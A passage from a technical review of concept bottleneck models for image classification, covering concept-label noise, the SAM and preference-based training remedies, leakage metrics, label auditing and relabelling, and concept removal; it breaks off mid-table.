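At 30% noise, f still works fairly well when given the correct concepts, identifying 89.4% of the birds. It identifies only 23.3% when given g's scores.

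Even those scores contain more information than the independent model used to reach 23.3%. The sequential model uses the same g but fits f to the scores that g actually produces, and it identified 47.0% of the birds at the same noise level. The independent model lost roughly half of the accuracy it could have achieved because f had learned from zeros and ones and then had to work with g's intermediate scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) identifies this mismatch between training and testing as the main weakness of independent training. Fitting f again to g's scores could therefore make an independently trained model with noisy labels much more accurate, with little extra work.

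At 40% noise this no longer helps much, because the sequential model also drops sharply, to 6.1%. The weights of the independent f are also wrong at that level. For Le Conte's sparrow, the five most important concepts kept roughly the same order at 20% noise, but at 40% "grey back" had lost most of its weight and irrelevant concepts had gained large weights.

Training on noisy labels also makes a model more sensitive to mistakes by the people who correct it. When Park and colleagues deliberately supplied a few wrong corrections, models trained on clean labels lost little performance, but models trained on noisy labels lost considerably more.

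### A study that found much smaller losses

Penaloza and colleagues flipped concept labels in the training data, left all the task labels correct, and trained g and f jointly. Besides species accuracy, they report concept AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a concept gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Unlike plain accuracy, AUC doesn't reward a model for calling every rare concept absent.

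Randomly flipping 10% to 40% of labels clearly lowered both task accuracy and concept AUC in the standard CBM on CUB and CelebA, but affected AwA2 less. The largest reported losses were about 25%.

They then tried a more realistic pattern of errors on CUB, based on the crowdworkers' certainty ratings. Labels with the highest rating had a 10% chance of being flipped, those with the next rating 20%, and so on up to 40%. If about 55% of the labels have the top rating, as in the audit of CUB's original labels, the average flip rate is between 14.5% and 23.5%.

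With added noise, the standard CBM identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 75.3% without it. This small loss is uncertain because accuracy under noise varied by 3.2 points between runs. The fall in concept AUC, from 0.937 to 0.876, is much clearer, and means that the share of image pairs that g puts in the wrong order roughly doubled, from 6.3% to 12.4%.

The difference in noise patterns does not obviously explain why Park and colleagues found a 16.6-point loss with fewer flips. In both studies each label is flipped by chance, and labels with a low certainty rating are not obviously less useful to the model. The difference in networks may not explain it either, since Park and colleagues found large losses with every network they tried.

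Training mode is the best explanation, and Park and colleagues' own comparison supports it. With 10% of the labels flipped, their independent model identified 57.7% of the birds and their joint model identified 75.2%. Changing only the training mode shifted accuracy by 17.5 points, more than the whole accuracy loss they had measured.

### Whether joint training hides the damage

A joint model could do well with bad concept labels because the species labels help g to recognise the true concepts despite the noise. A less desirable possible explanation is leakage, where g's concept scores carry other information about the species instead of representing the concepts.

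Earlier work gives reason to suspect leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that joint models are more prone to it than sequential ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a finding that joint training caused significant leakage even when researchers had explicitly removed correlations between the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests for leakage using data where the concept labels don't help predict the task label, so any success at the task must come from something else in the concept scores.

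The two noise studies allow a similar test of whether joint training protects the concepts or hides the damage to them. Task accuracy should hold up in both cases, but concept quality should hold up only if training protects the concepts, and fall if it hides the damage.

Penaloza and colleagues ran a further experiment that shows which of these happens. They altered labels within groups of related concepts, as when an annotator calls red wings brown, and varied the probability that a group's label was altered. These are the results for the standard joint CBM:

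| Groups altered | CUB accuracy | CUB concept AUC | AwA2 accuracy | AwA2 concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 0.937 | 90.0% | 0.959 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 0.914 | 87.9% | 0.922 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 0.851 | 88.0% | 0.877 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 0.757 | 88.0% | 0.815 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 0.652 | 87.8% | 0.735 |

On AwA2, raising noise from 10% to 40% left task accuracy almost unchanged but lowered concept AUC from 0.922 to 0.735. Someone who checked only task accuracy would miss this damage.

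Having 85 concepts, more than enough to tell 50 animals apart, is probably not the only reason a model can predict animals well despite poor concept scores. When Park and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in AwA2, their sequential model got 75.3% of the concepts and 70.1% of the animals right. Their joint model got only 57.4% of the concepts right but 81.7% of the animals. If f had only the concepts to work with, worse concept scores should not have led to better predictions.

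On CUB, the concept scores of Park and colleagues' joint models are each only a few points below the share of labels left unflipped (57.3% against 60% at the highest noise level). A network that had memorised the flipped labels might score this way, because it would repeat the errors in the labels of similar training birds when it labelled each test bird. But so would a network that predicted the concepts almost perfectly, if the test labels had also been flipped. The printed results can't rule out flipped test labels in the joint runs. The test labels can't have been flipped in the independent runs, where g scored 85.4% at 40% noise, because no predictor could match randomly flipped labels that often.

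Penaloza and colleagues describe flipping only the training labels, so their results don't have this ambiguity, and their concept AUC fell too. The evidence for hidden damage therefore holds without the doubtful numbers. A joint model's task accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its concept labels, so someone checking such a model needs carefully labelled images to test the concepts directly.

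### Flatter solutions and targeted corrections

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for use afterwards.

The training remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that looks for weights where the loss is not only low but stays low under small changes. Written out, with w for the weights and L for the loss, it solves

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ],

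where ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Each training step has three parts. The program finds the small change that raises the loss most, computes the gradient at that worse point, and uses this gradient to update the original weights. Fitting one odd label tends to require finely tuned weights, so this should discourage g from memorising mistakes. For a simplified model with two linear layers, Park and colleagues show that SAM acts like a penalty on large internal activations and large final weights.

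SAM improved accuracy modestly. On CUB, it raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. Susceptible concepts gained about 4 points of accuracy, while the others hardly changed. On AwA2, the gain in task accuracy grew with the noise, from 1.3 points on clean labels to 4.7 points at 40% noise.

On CUB, however, SAM raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no added noise. That 4.7-point gain was larger than at any noise level except 30%, where it was 5.2 points. SAM seems to improve this model's training in general, more than it corrects for bad labels specifically. In a separate comparison with two older methods for noisy labels, SAM reached only 50.4% at 20% noise, about the same as ordinary training in the main experiment. At 30% noise, one of the older methods, symmetric cross-entropy, matched it.

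The other remedy is to have a person correct the concepts that the model is least sure about. The program ranks each concept score ĉ by its entropy,

H(ĉ) = −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ),

which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. An "orange beak" score of 0.5 therefore goes to the person before a score of 0.9.

Correcting the most uncertain (highest-entropy) concepts works far better than correcting concepts at random. In the model with 20% of its training labels flipped, five corrections per photograph raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2% when applied to the most uncertain concepts, and to 56.2% when applied at random. Ten corrections raised it to 82.0% and 62.1%, respectively. Combining SAM with ten corrections to the most uncertain concepts gave 85.1%. But at 40% noise, even this combination reached only 12.4%, because correct concept scores help little when f has bad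 weights.

Park and colleagues justify the ranking with a short derivation. The benefit of correcting concept i is roughly

|w_i · (∂L/∂f) · (ĉ_i − c_i)|,

where w_i is the concept's weight in f, ∂L/∂f is how strongly the loss responds to f's output, and c_i is the true value. If all the weights are about equal, what matters is the expected error in the score. For a score that correctly reflects the odds, this is 2ĉ(1 − ĉ), which peaks at 0.5 just as entropy does.

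The assumption of equal weights fits poorly with their finding that the most damaged concepts have the largest weights. Ranking concepts by weight times uncertainty might work better. The larger practical drawback is the labour, because someone has to answer five or ten questions about every photograph for as long as the model is in use, and none of these answers improves the model.

### A loss based on preferences

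Penaloza and colleagues instead replace the usual concept loss, cross-entropy, with Concept Preference Optimization (CPO). Cross-entropy treats every label as correct and penalises g for giving it a probability below 1, while CPO assumes only that the label is preferable to g's own prediction. CPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

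For each concept in an image, the program draws a guess c′ at random using g's predicted probability. If g scores "orange beak" at 0.9, the guess will be "present" nine times out of ten. It then compares the guess with the dataset's label c through the loss

−log σ( log π(c|x) − log π(c′|x) ),

where π(c|x) is the probability that g gives to value c for image x, and σ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The full formula also allows for prior beliefs about the concepts, which cancel out if all values are equally likely beforehand.)

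- If the guess matches the label, the difference is zero and the loss is constant, so g learns nothing from this label.
- If the guess differs from the label, the loss works out as −log π(c|x), which is ordinary cross-entropy.

Let p be the probability that g gives to the dataset's label. Cross-entropy pulls on g's raw score with strength 1 − p. Under CPO the guess differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so the average pull is (1 − p)(1 − p):

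| Probability g gives to the label | Pull of cross-entropy | Average pull of CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that a wrong label distorts the CPO gradient no more than it distorts the cross-entropy gradient. This result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because CPO's gradient is smaller for every label, right or wrong. Halving the cross-entropy loss would satisfy the same bound.

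CPO also reduces the pull of a wrong label least when g gives that label a low probability, which is when a reduction would be most useful. If g has learned that a bird has an orange beak and is then trained on a wrong "absent" label, it gives that label a probability of perhaps 0.1, and CPO pulls g towards it almost as strongly as cross-entropy does. Once g has begun to memorise the mistake and the probability has reached 0.9, CPO's pull is only a tenth as strong as cross-entropy's, so it pushes g much less towards certainty.

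Suppose g gives the same "orange beak" score to every bird in a group, all of them have orange beaks, and a fifth of the labels are flipped. The opposing pulls of the correct and flipped labels balance at a score of 0.8 under cross-entropy and about 0.67 under CPO, which is less confident but still above one half. This agrees with an example in which Penaloza and colleagues blocked out the part of a photograph containing a bird's white underparts. The cross-entropy model scored "white underparts" at 0.01, indicating near-certain absence, while the CPO model scored it at 0.53.

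The measured gains are larger than those of SAM. On CUB, CPO compares with cross-entropy in the standard joint CBM as follows:

| Added noise | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Scaled to certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 40% of groups altered | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

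Training takes only about 5% longer and the model has no extra parameters, so CPO is cheap to try.

But in the last row, noise again hurt concept predictions much more than species predictions. With 40% of the groups altered, the CPO model identified birds nearly as well as it did without added noise, but its concept AUC was far lower.

CPO's benefit may come partly from its weaker pull toward the concept labels, which gives the task loss more influence over g, much as a smaller λ would. Tuning λ may have offset this, but only roughly, because the teams tried just three values. In sequential training, where the task loss can't reach g, CPO raised CUB accuracy by only 1.1 points on labels without added noise, compared with 4.7 points in joint training. Testing sequential CPO models on noisy labels would show how much of the benefit remains when the task loss can't influence g.

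The comparison may also favour CPO because of a training procedure that corrects a random quarter of the concepts. Penaloza and colleagues report that the CPO models benefited from this procedure. They mention using it for some of the other models, but not for the standard cross-entropy CBM.

### What random flips leave out

Independent random flips are the easiest kind of error to undo. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and before the flipping, all photographs of a species had the same labels. Taking the majority vote within each species again would make the flips that ruined Park and colleagues' model almost harmless. With 20% of the labels flipped, this would restore practically every label. With 40% flipped, roughly one vote in ten would still be wrong.

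Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way, and with more data the model only reproduces them more faithfully. Suppose annotators miss the orange beak in 60% of the photographs that show one, but never report one that isn't there. Even with unlimited data, g would learn to score an orange beak at 0.4, which counts as absent. If 40% of all the labels were flipped at random instead, the score would be 0.6, which counts as present. For a concept with 5% prevalence, the one-sided mistakes affect only 3% of the labels but still make g wrong, while randomly flipping 40% of the labels would not. Real annotation errors are often one-sided, as with CelebA's "goatee" labels.

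Both teams also tested errors more complex than simple flips. Penaloza and colleagues experimented with certainty ratings and concept groups, while Park and colleagues tested noise within groups and a scheme in which an error in one concept also disturbs the next concept on the list. The overall losses were similar to those from simple flips. But in all of these designs, chance decides which photographs get wrong labels, so no species or type of image gets the same wrong label every time.

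Another experiment by Park and colleagues comes closer to testing systematic error. They had ChatGPT label CUB's concepts for each species, without looking at individual photographs. Its labels agreed with the reference labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure presumably counts only "present" labels, since two lists that consist mostly of "absent" would agree far more often. Yet a CBM trained on the ChatGPT labels identified 68.5% of the birds, a loss of 5.8 points. Randomly flipping just 10% of the labels had lowered accuracy by nearly three times as much.

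This is probably because ChatGPT made the same mistakes for every photograph of a species. If it wrongly lists an orange beak for a black-beaked bird, g can learn to give a high "orange beak" score to anything that looks like that bird, and f can use the score to identify it. Consistent mistakes like this can make the explanations false while barely affecting the predictions, whereas random flips hurt the predictions because they make the labels inconsistent.

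Labeling mistakes repeated in every example would also defeat the remedies. Entropy ranking finds scores near 0.5, but g would score these mistakes confidently, so a person would be asked to check them last. CPO would keep pushing g towards the wrong label until g predicted it.

Testing for this kind of fault requires images that break the usual link between a species and its features. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces synthetic bird images in which a different attribute replaces one that the species normally has. Concept-based models often failed to identify the substitute. A model can pass every test on ordinary photographs and still fail this one, because in those photographs it can get the concept scores right by identifying the species and assigning its usual features.

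## Finding the faulty concepts and choosing a repair

Good task accuracy doesn't show that the concept labels are sound. Debole and colleagues compared a CBM trained on each dataset's existing concept labels with CBMs trained on the output of vision-language models, including LF-CBM, whose concept predictor is trained to match CLIP's similarity scores. The tasks were to detect a red pill shape in Shapes3D and predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA. They measured task performance with F1, which combines precision and recall.

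| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM, existing labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| CelebA | CBM, existing labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 |

On CelebA, the model with much worse concepts did better at the task. (These AUC figures are comparable only with each other, because a later paper from the same group reports much higher values for the same models.) Finding the fault requires testing the concepts themselves, and each kind of fault needs a different test.

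### Auditing a sample

For single wrong labels, the most direct test is an audit. An expert labels a random sample again without seeing the old labels, and someone counts the disagreements. Suppose 24 of 200 labels for "orange beak" turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

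For a rare concept, this figure is a poor guide to the error rate among "present" labels. If 5% of the labels are "present", the sample will contain only about ten of them. If four of those ten are wrong, the true error rate among "present" labels could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The expert should therefore draw two samples, say 200 "present" labels and 200 "absent" ones. If 80 of the "present" labels and 2 of the "absent" labels are wrong, the estimated error rates are 40% (with a margin of 7 points) and 1%. Weighting each rate by how common the label is gives an overall error rate of 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%.

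Even a 1% error rate among "absent" labels can mean missing many orange beaks, because these labels outnumber "present" labels nineteen to one. In 1,000 photographs, 30 of the 50 "present" labels are right, and 9.5 of the 950 "absent" labels are on photographs that show an orange beak. The labels therefore miss about a quarter of all orange beaks. This estimate is rough, because 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%, which would mean missing from 4% to more than half of the beaks. If missed positives matter, the "absent" sample should be the larger one.

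Checking 400 labels for each of CUB's 112 concepts would take 44,800 judgements. But the voted CUB labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so there are only 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate labels, and an ornithologist could check them all with half as many judgements. This would show whether each label is true of the species, but not whether the feature is visible in a given photograph.

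Auditors also make mistakes. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, and Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the two efforts agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right. Their estimates of the error rate are 11.1% and 15.7%. It makes sense to have two people audit at least part of each sample. If they can't agree, as with CelebA's "high cheekbones", the concept needs a better definition before anyone can say how many of its labels are wrong.

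### Ranking the suspects

An audit of a sample of labels estimates how many are wrong overall but finds only the wrong ones in that sample. To find the rest, a program can rank labels by how far a trained model's predictions differ from them.

Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, adapted an existing method, confident learning, to images with many labels. They train a classifier by cross-validation, so each image is scored by a copy of the model that was not trained on it. A label's "self-confidence" is the probability the classifier gives it. If the classifier gives a concept probability p of being present, a "present" label has self-confidence p and an "absent" label has 1 − p. Confident learning flags suspicious labels using a separate threshold for each label value, because a classifier may be generally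 less confident about one value than the other.

The method also computes one score per image, since an expert who has opened a photograph may as well check all its concepts. It sorts the image's self-confidence scores from highest to lowest and takes a running average in which each new score counts for 80%. With scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, the average goes from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.22. One very suspicious label is enough to give the image a low score, and several lower it further.

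They tried this on CelebA with a few attributes, such as eyeglasses and neckties. Checking by hand, they found at least one wrong label in 15 of 100 random images and in 67 of the 100 images ranked most suspicious. An expert working from the top of the list would find errors about 4.5 times as fast as one checking at random, at least at first.

Newer detectors track a label throughout training instead of checking it once. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) found that no method was best in every setting. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all passes through the training data, then measured how far the strongest competing label's average exceeded the given label's. A yes-or-no concept has only one competing label, so this is the same as ranking labels by their average self-confidence (the probability the model assigns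 to the given label) during training, which any training program can record. The paper also found that cross-validation was usually unnecessary for methods other than confident learning.

The hardest part is telling a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult image, since a model struggles with both. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, use the fact that models tend to learn difficult images eventually. After each training pass, they take the entropy of the prediction, count it as positive if the prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, and add up the values. For a difficult image with a correct label, the values start out negative and later turn positive, so the sum ends up near the middle. For a mislabelled image, they mostly stay negative. On CheXpert x-rays with real labelling errors, with the majority opinion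 of five radiologists taken as the truth, the method reached an F1 of 83.6% at finding wrong labels, compared with 80.3% for the next best method and 68.9% for confident learning.

Li and colleagues designed their method for images with one label each, so someone would have to apply it separately to each column of a concept table. Pickler and colleagues also define their task with one label per image. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) notes that only a few studies have examined label noise in multi-label data, and it distinguishes missing labels from extra ones. Someone repairing a concept table should first test a detector on it by deliberately flipping some labels and counting how many the detector finds.

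A person still has to confirm each suspect label. When Guo ranked ImageNet's images by the average confidence of 66 classifiers in the given label, 58% of the lowest-ranked images were mislabelled, against 11.1% of all images. Such a list is very useful for finding errors, but the other 42% of its labels were correct. Automatically flipping yes-or-no labels on a list this accurate would introduce about three errors for every four it fixed. Checking is becoming easier, though. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new relabelling of ImageNet in which people worked with suggestions from an object detector and multimodal models, and argues that such models make it more manageable to label everything in each image of a dataset this large.

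All these detectors look for labels that disagree with the model's predictions, so they miss mistakes the model has learned, such as CUB's "black underparts" label for the few black terns that are white underneath.

### Where in the image the score comes from

A wrongly attributed concept can have consistent labels, so it is more useful to check what its score responds to. The easiest check is to read how the concept's labels were made. For example, the OAI dataset's documentation shows that nobody graded some of the knees for sclerosis, which no test on the x-rays themselves would reveal.

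A localisation test checks whether the score for a concept that belongs to one part of the image comes from that part. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". Margeloiu and colleagues noted that the maps themselves might be wrong, since saliency methods may not suit concept models.

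Later work supports their suspicion. CUB records the positions of body parts, so researchers could check whether a map peaks near the right part. Saralajew and colleagues cite a study in which most concepts of standard CBMs failed this check on all eight networks tried. Training on VLM labels doesn't fix the problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) shows examples in which both VLG-CBM and LF-CBM focused on the area near the eye when scoring "pink mouth".

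Blurring the body part that a concept refers to avoids the doubts about saliency maps, because it measures the effect of changing the image. Saralajew and colleagues did this and recorded how far the score fell, then blurred a random area for comparison. If "black tail" depends on the tail, blurring the tail should lower the score much more than blurring a random area.

They applied this test to a concept embedding model (CEM), a relative of the CBM that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score from 0 to 1. Blurring the correct part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The model was clearly using the blurred part, but someone reading its concept scores would hardly have noticed a change.

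In their model built from small image patches, the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, did fall with blurring. They fell by 0.755 when the blurred part was the head but by only 0.135 for other parts, which fits the earlier finding that this model uses the head to predict many body and tail concepts.

A failed localisation test doesn't show whether the labels or the concept predictor caused the failure. Training the same network on different labels for the same concept can help to distinguish the two causes. The earlier comparison of voted and per-image CUB labels did this and showed that the voted labels were at least partly responsible. Localisation tests also need known part positions, and they can't be used for concepts such as "small" that have no particular location.

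Labels that come from CLIP can be checked in a related way. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP's raw score is a poor measure of whether an image contains a concept. The researchers split the score into one component from the object's location and another from its surroundings. The object component detected the concept much better, while the surroundings component did poorly. A high CLIP score that comes mostly from the surroundings is therefore a reason to distrust the label.

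### The LEAK metric

A score can also carry information from elsewhere without any visible sign. Debole and colleagues measure this leakage by asking whether concepts that should be nearly useless for the task turn out to be useful. Their metric, LEAK, takes five steps:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts on the list and train a linear classifier to predict the task label from their true values. Call its F1 score the truth score.
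3. Train a second linear classifier on the model's predicted scores for the same ℓ concepts. Subtract the truth score from its F1 to get gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, replace negative gaps with zero, and average.
5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average truth score, so that the largest possible result is 1.

As a formula,

LEAK = (1 / (k · Z)) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k.

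Suppose a model has three concepts. As concepts are added, the true labels give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the predicted scores give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, and they average 0.117 when the negative gap is set to zero. The F1 scores from the true labels average 0.667, so Z is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333 and LEAK is 0.117 / 0.333 = 0.35.

On CelebA, the CBM trained on existing labels had a LEAK of 0.41, and VLG-CBM had 0.92. The gaps for individual concepts can also help identify which concepts leak. In the first model, "big lips" and "bald" appeared to add the most leakage, which suggests that their scores contained other information about gender.

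A low LEAK is harder to interpret, because scores that predict the task badly produce negative gaps, which count as zero. On CUB, for example, LaBo, a CBM that uses CLIP's similarity scores directly, had a LEAK of 0.01, but its task F1 was only 0.27 and its concept AUC 0.25.

LEAK also treats the existing labels as correct, so it can't detect information that is already in them and is most useful when they have been audited. On CUB, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave their task predictors the voted concept labels and predicted the species correctly about 99% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original per-image labels and reached at most 37.5% accuracy. A CBM with 70% accuracy could therefore appear free of leakage by the first comparison and show heavy leakage by the second.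 The second figure isn't a strict limit, because a model may detect degrees of a feature that yes-or-no labels leave out.

There are two simpler tests for the same problem. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models for the OAI x-rays with only one concept each. Predicting severity from a concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single score must have contained information beyond the concept's value.

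Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead trained the same model several times and combined the concept predictor from one run with the task predictor from another. If "red" means red in both runs, the swap should barely lower accuracy. On drawings of coloured shapes, with a very small weight on the concept loss, the original models classified 99.6% of the drawings correctly and the swapped ones 20.5%, about the same as guessing among five classes. The concept scores matched the true concepts 51.6% of the time, also close to guessing.

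On CUB, with a normal weight on the concept loss, swapping parts between models lowered accuracy by less than one point, and none of the 112 concepts counted as unreliable. This is consistent with the localisation tests, because two models trained on the same voted labels can both learn to predict "black tail" from the head, and their parts will then work together.

### Reading the list and splitting the results

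Tests of labels or pixels can't find a spurious concept if its labels are correct and its score comes from the right part of the image. Someone who knows the subject has to read the list of concepts and judge whether each one should still help where the model will be used. For example, an ornithologist would immediately question "beach" in a list of concepts for identifying birds.

Checking concepts by name works only if the list is short. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from a large pool of concepts that a program has discovered and keep only those a task needs. They point out that people can check a few dozen names but not thousands. They also warn that the model may rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason, which the name alone won't show. A later section covers sessions in which users marked the concepts they considered spurious.

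Measuring accuracy by subgroup can reveal problems that a reader misses. In the earlier collection, 95 of 100 seabirds and 5 of 100 warblers were on beaches. A model that looked only at the beach would get 95% of these photographs right overall, but it would get every seabird away from the beach and every warbler on it wrong, which is zero accuracy in two of the four subgroups.

Those two groups have only five photographs each, too few to measure anything short of complete failure, so it is worth collecting more photographs of gulls in fields just for the test. A low score on them could also occur because the birds are smaller or partly hidden by grass. To separate these explanations, someone can change only the "beach" score and see whether the predicted bird changes.

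### Why the weights don't settle it

The weights of the task predictor are not a substitute for these tests, because a weight only shows how the model used a concept to fit its training data. Keeping concepts with large weights and deleting those with small ones would keep "beach" in the collection above, where its large weight is part of the fault.

A valid concept can have a small weight for several reasons. If orange beaks and orange legs always occur together in the data, weights of 3 and 0 for the two concepts give exactly the same predictions as weights of 0 and 3, so a good concept can end up with no weight. A valid concept may also have a small weight because noisy labels made its scores unreliable, in which case better labels would make it more useful. And a concept can matter a lot for one rare species but very little for the other 199.

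The weights may not reflect how much the true concepts matter. Margeloiu and colleagues compared each concept's importance in a CUB model with its importance when the task predictor received true values. The two were loosely related, with an R² of 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that a task predictor can also mislead by relying on how many concepts are present and hardly on which ones. When they tested for this by shuffling the concepts before passing them to the task predictor, accuracy on CUB fell to 0.5%, so the identity of the concepts did matter there.

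Influence functions can rank concepts by how much removing them would change the model, as the next section describes, but neither a large effect nor a large weight is evidence that a concept is faulty.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | What it costs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct single labels | The concept is valid and its errors are scattered | An expert's time for each suspect label, then an update of the model | Almost nothing, if a person confirms each change |
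| Relabel or rename the concept | The labels track something other than the name | New labels for the column, or only a new name | The old labels or, after renaming, the concept that people wanted |
| Delete the concept | It is spurious, or nobody can label it reliably | Little labelling, but usually some new training | Any valid information in the column, and perhaps accuracy |
| Delete whole examples | The image is unusable, or most of its labels are wrong | Very little | All the image's correct labels, and often a rare case |

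The effort needed to correct labels depends mostly on how well the suspect labels are ranked. If 12% of labels are wrong, an expert checking at random needs to look at about 830 to find 100 errors. If the expert works from a list of suspects of which 60% are wrong, about 170 are enough.

Renaming a concept is easy, but it helps only if the model should be using whatever the column actually tracks. "A loud caw" could accurately be renamed "looks like a crow", but the new name would be useless for explaining why a bird is a crow.

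Deleting whole examples is common in ordinary classification, where each image has one label. Pickler and colleagues cite work in which deletion helped even when the detector of wrong labels was imperfect, because the wrong labels did more harm than the lost images. Deletion works poorly for concept tables because each image has many labels. Removing a CUB photograph because of one wrong label also discards its 111 other labels. If 10% of all labels were wrong at random, practically every photograph would contain an error, leaving nothing to train on. Leaving only the doubtful label out of the concept loss keeps the photograph's other labels.

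Deleting images with suspect labels also removes unusual images with correct labels, because detectors flag those too. A photograph of a gull in a field may be one of very few from which the model can learn not to rely on the beach. Wu and colleagues proposed dropping only a small number of unusable images from CelebA.

### Relabelling from a few hundred images

The usual argument for deleting a badly labelled concept is that labelling it again would cost too much. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues present a way to do it with expert labels for as little as 1% of the images. Their model, VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided CBM), works as follows:

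1. An existing vision model, either CLIP or DINO, turns every image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists.
2. Experts label the concepts in a few images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the other images. This statistical method predicts a value for a new point from the labelled points near it, and its uncertainty grows as they get further away.
4. A linear task predictor learns from the resulting concept scores, using the task labels of all the training images.

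The similarity between two images with lists z and z′ is α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²), where the program learns α and ρ from the data. When ρ is small, a label affects only very similar images.

The experiments began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, the Gaussian process's own uncertainty determined which concepts to ask about. Besides the familiar datasets, they used Derma, a collection of about 10,000 skin lesions whose seven concepts are lesion types. The table gives the F1 score for concepts, using CLIP as the vision model:

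| Dataset | Images labelled | VH-CBM | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | Best CBM with VLM labels | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM had better concepts than every CBM with VLM labels, and on all four datasets it either beat a CBM trained on all the labels or came within 0.08 of it. Its task F1 on CUB was 0.80, against 0.69 for the fully labelled CBM. Its scores were also much better calibrated, meaning that a concept given a probability of 0.8 is present about 80% of the time. This makes it easier to see which concepts need more labels.

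VH-CBM did well partly because it started from an existing vision model, CLIP or DINO, while the ordinary CBM had to train its own concept predictor. A plain linear classifier on DINO's output did as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma, so a team could try that first.

The "expert" labels in these experiments were also the datasets' existing ones. On CelebA they include the errors that Wu and colleagues found, and on CUB they are presumably the voted labels. With 340 labelled images, it was possible to reproduce much of an existing column of labels. That is good evidence that the same number could spread a corrected column, but nobody has tested this directly. Spreading labels by similarity can also introduce errors. A black tern with white underparts looks much like other black terns, so it may well receive their label.

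These results strongly support trying to relabel a valid concept with bad labels before deleting it. An expert can relabel a few hundred images in a few days, and the model keeps a concept that people can check and correct.

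## What deleting a concept does to the predictions

When new labels can't repair a concept, the remaining option is to delete it. Papers use "removal" for three different operations, and the same photograph can get a different prediction under each.

**Masking** sets the concept's score or weight to zero and changes nothing else. **Refitting** leaves the concept out and trains only the task predictor f again, on the existing concept predictor g's scores for the other concepts. **Retraining** deletes the concept's labels from the training data and trains both g and f again.

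| Operation | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The deleted concept's contribution | g and all other weights | How much does the current model rely on this concept? |
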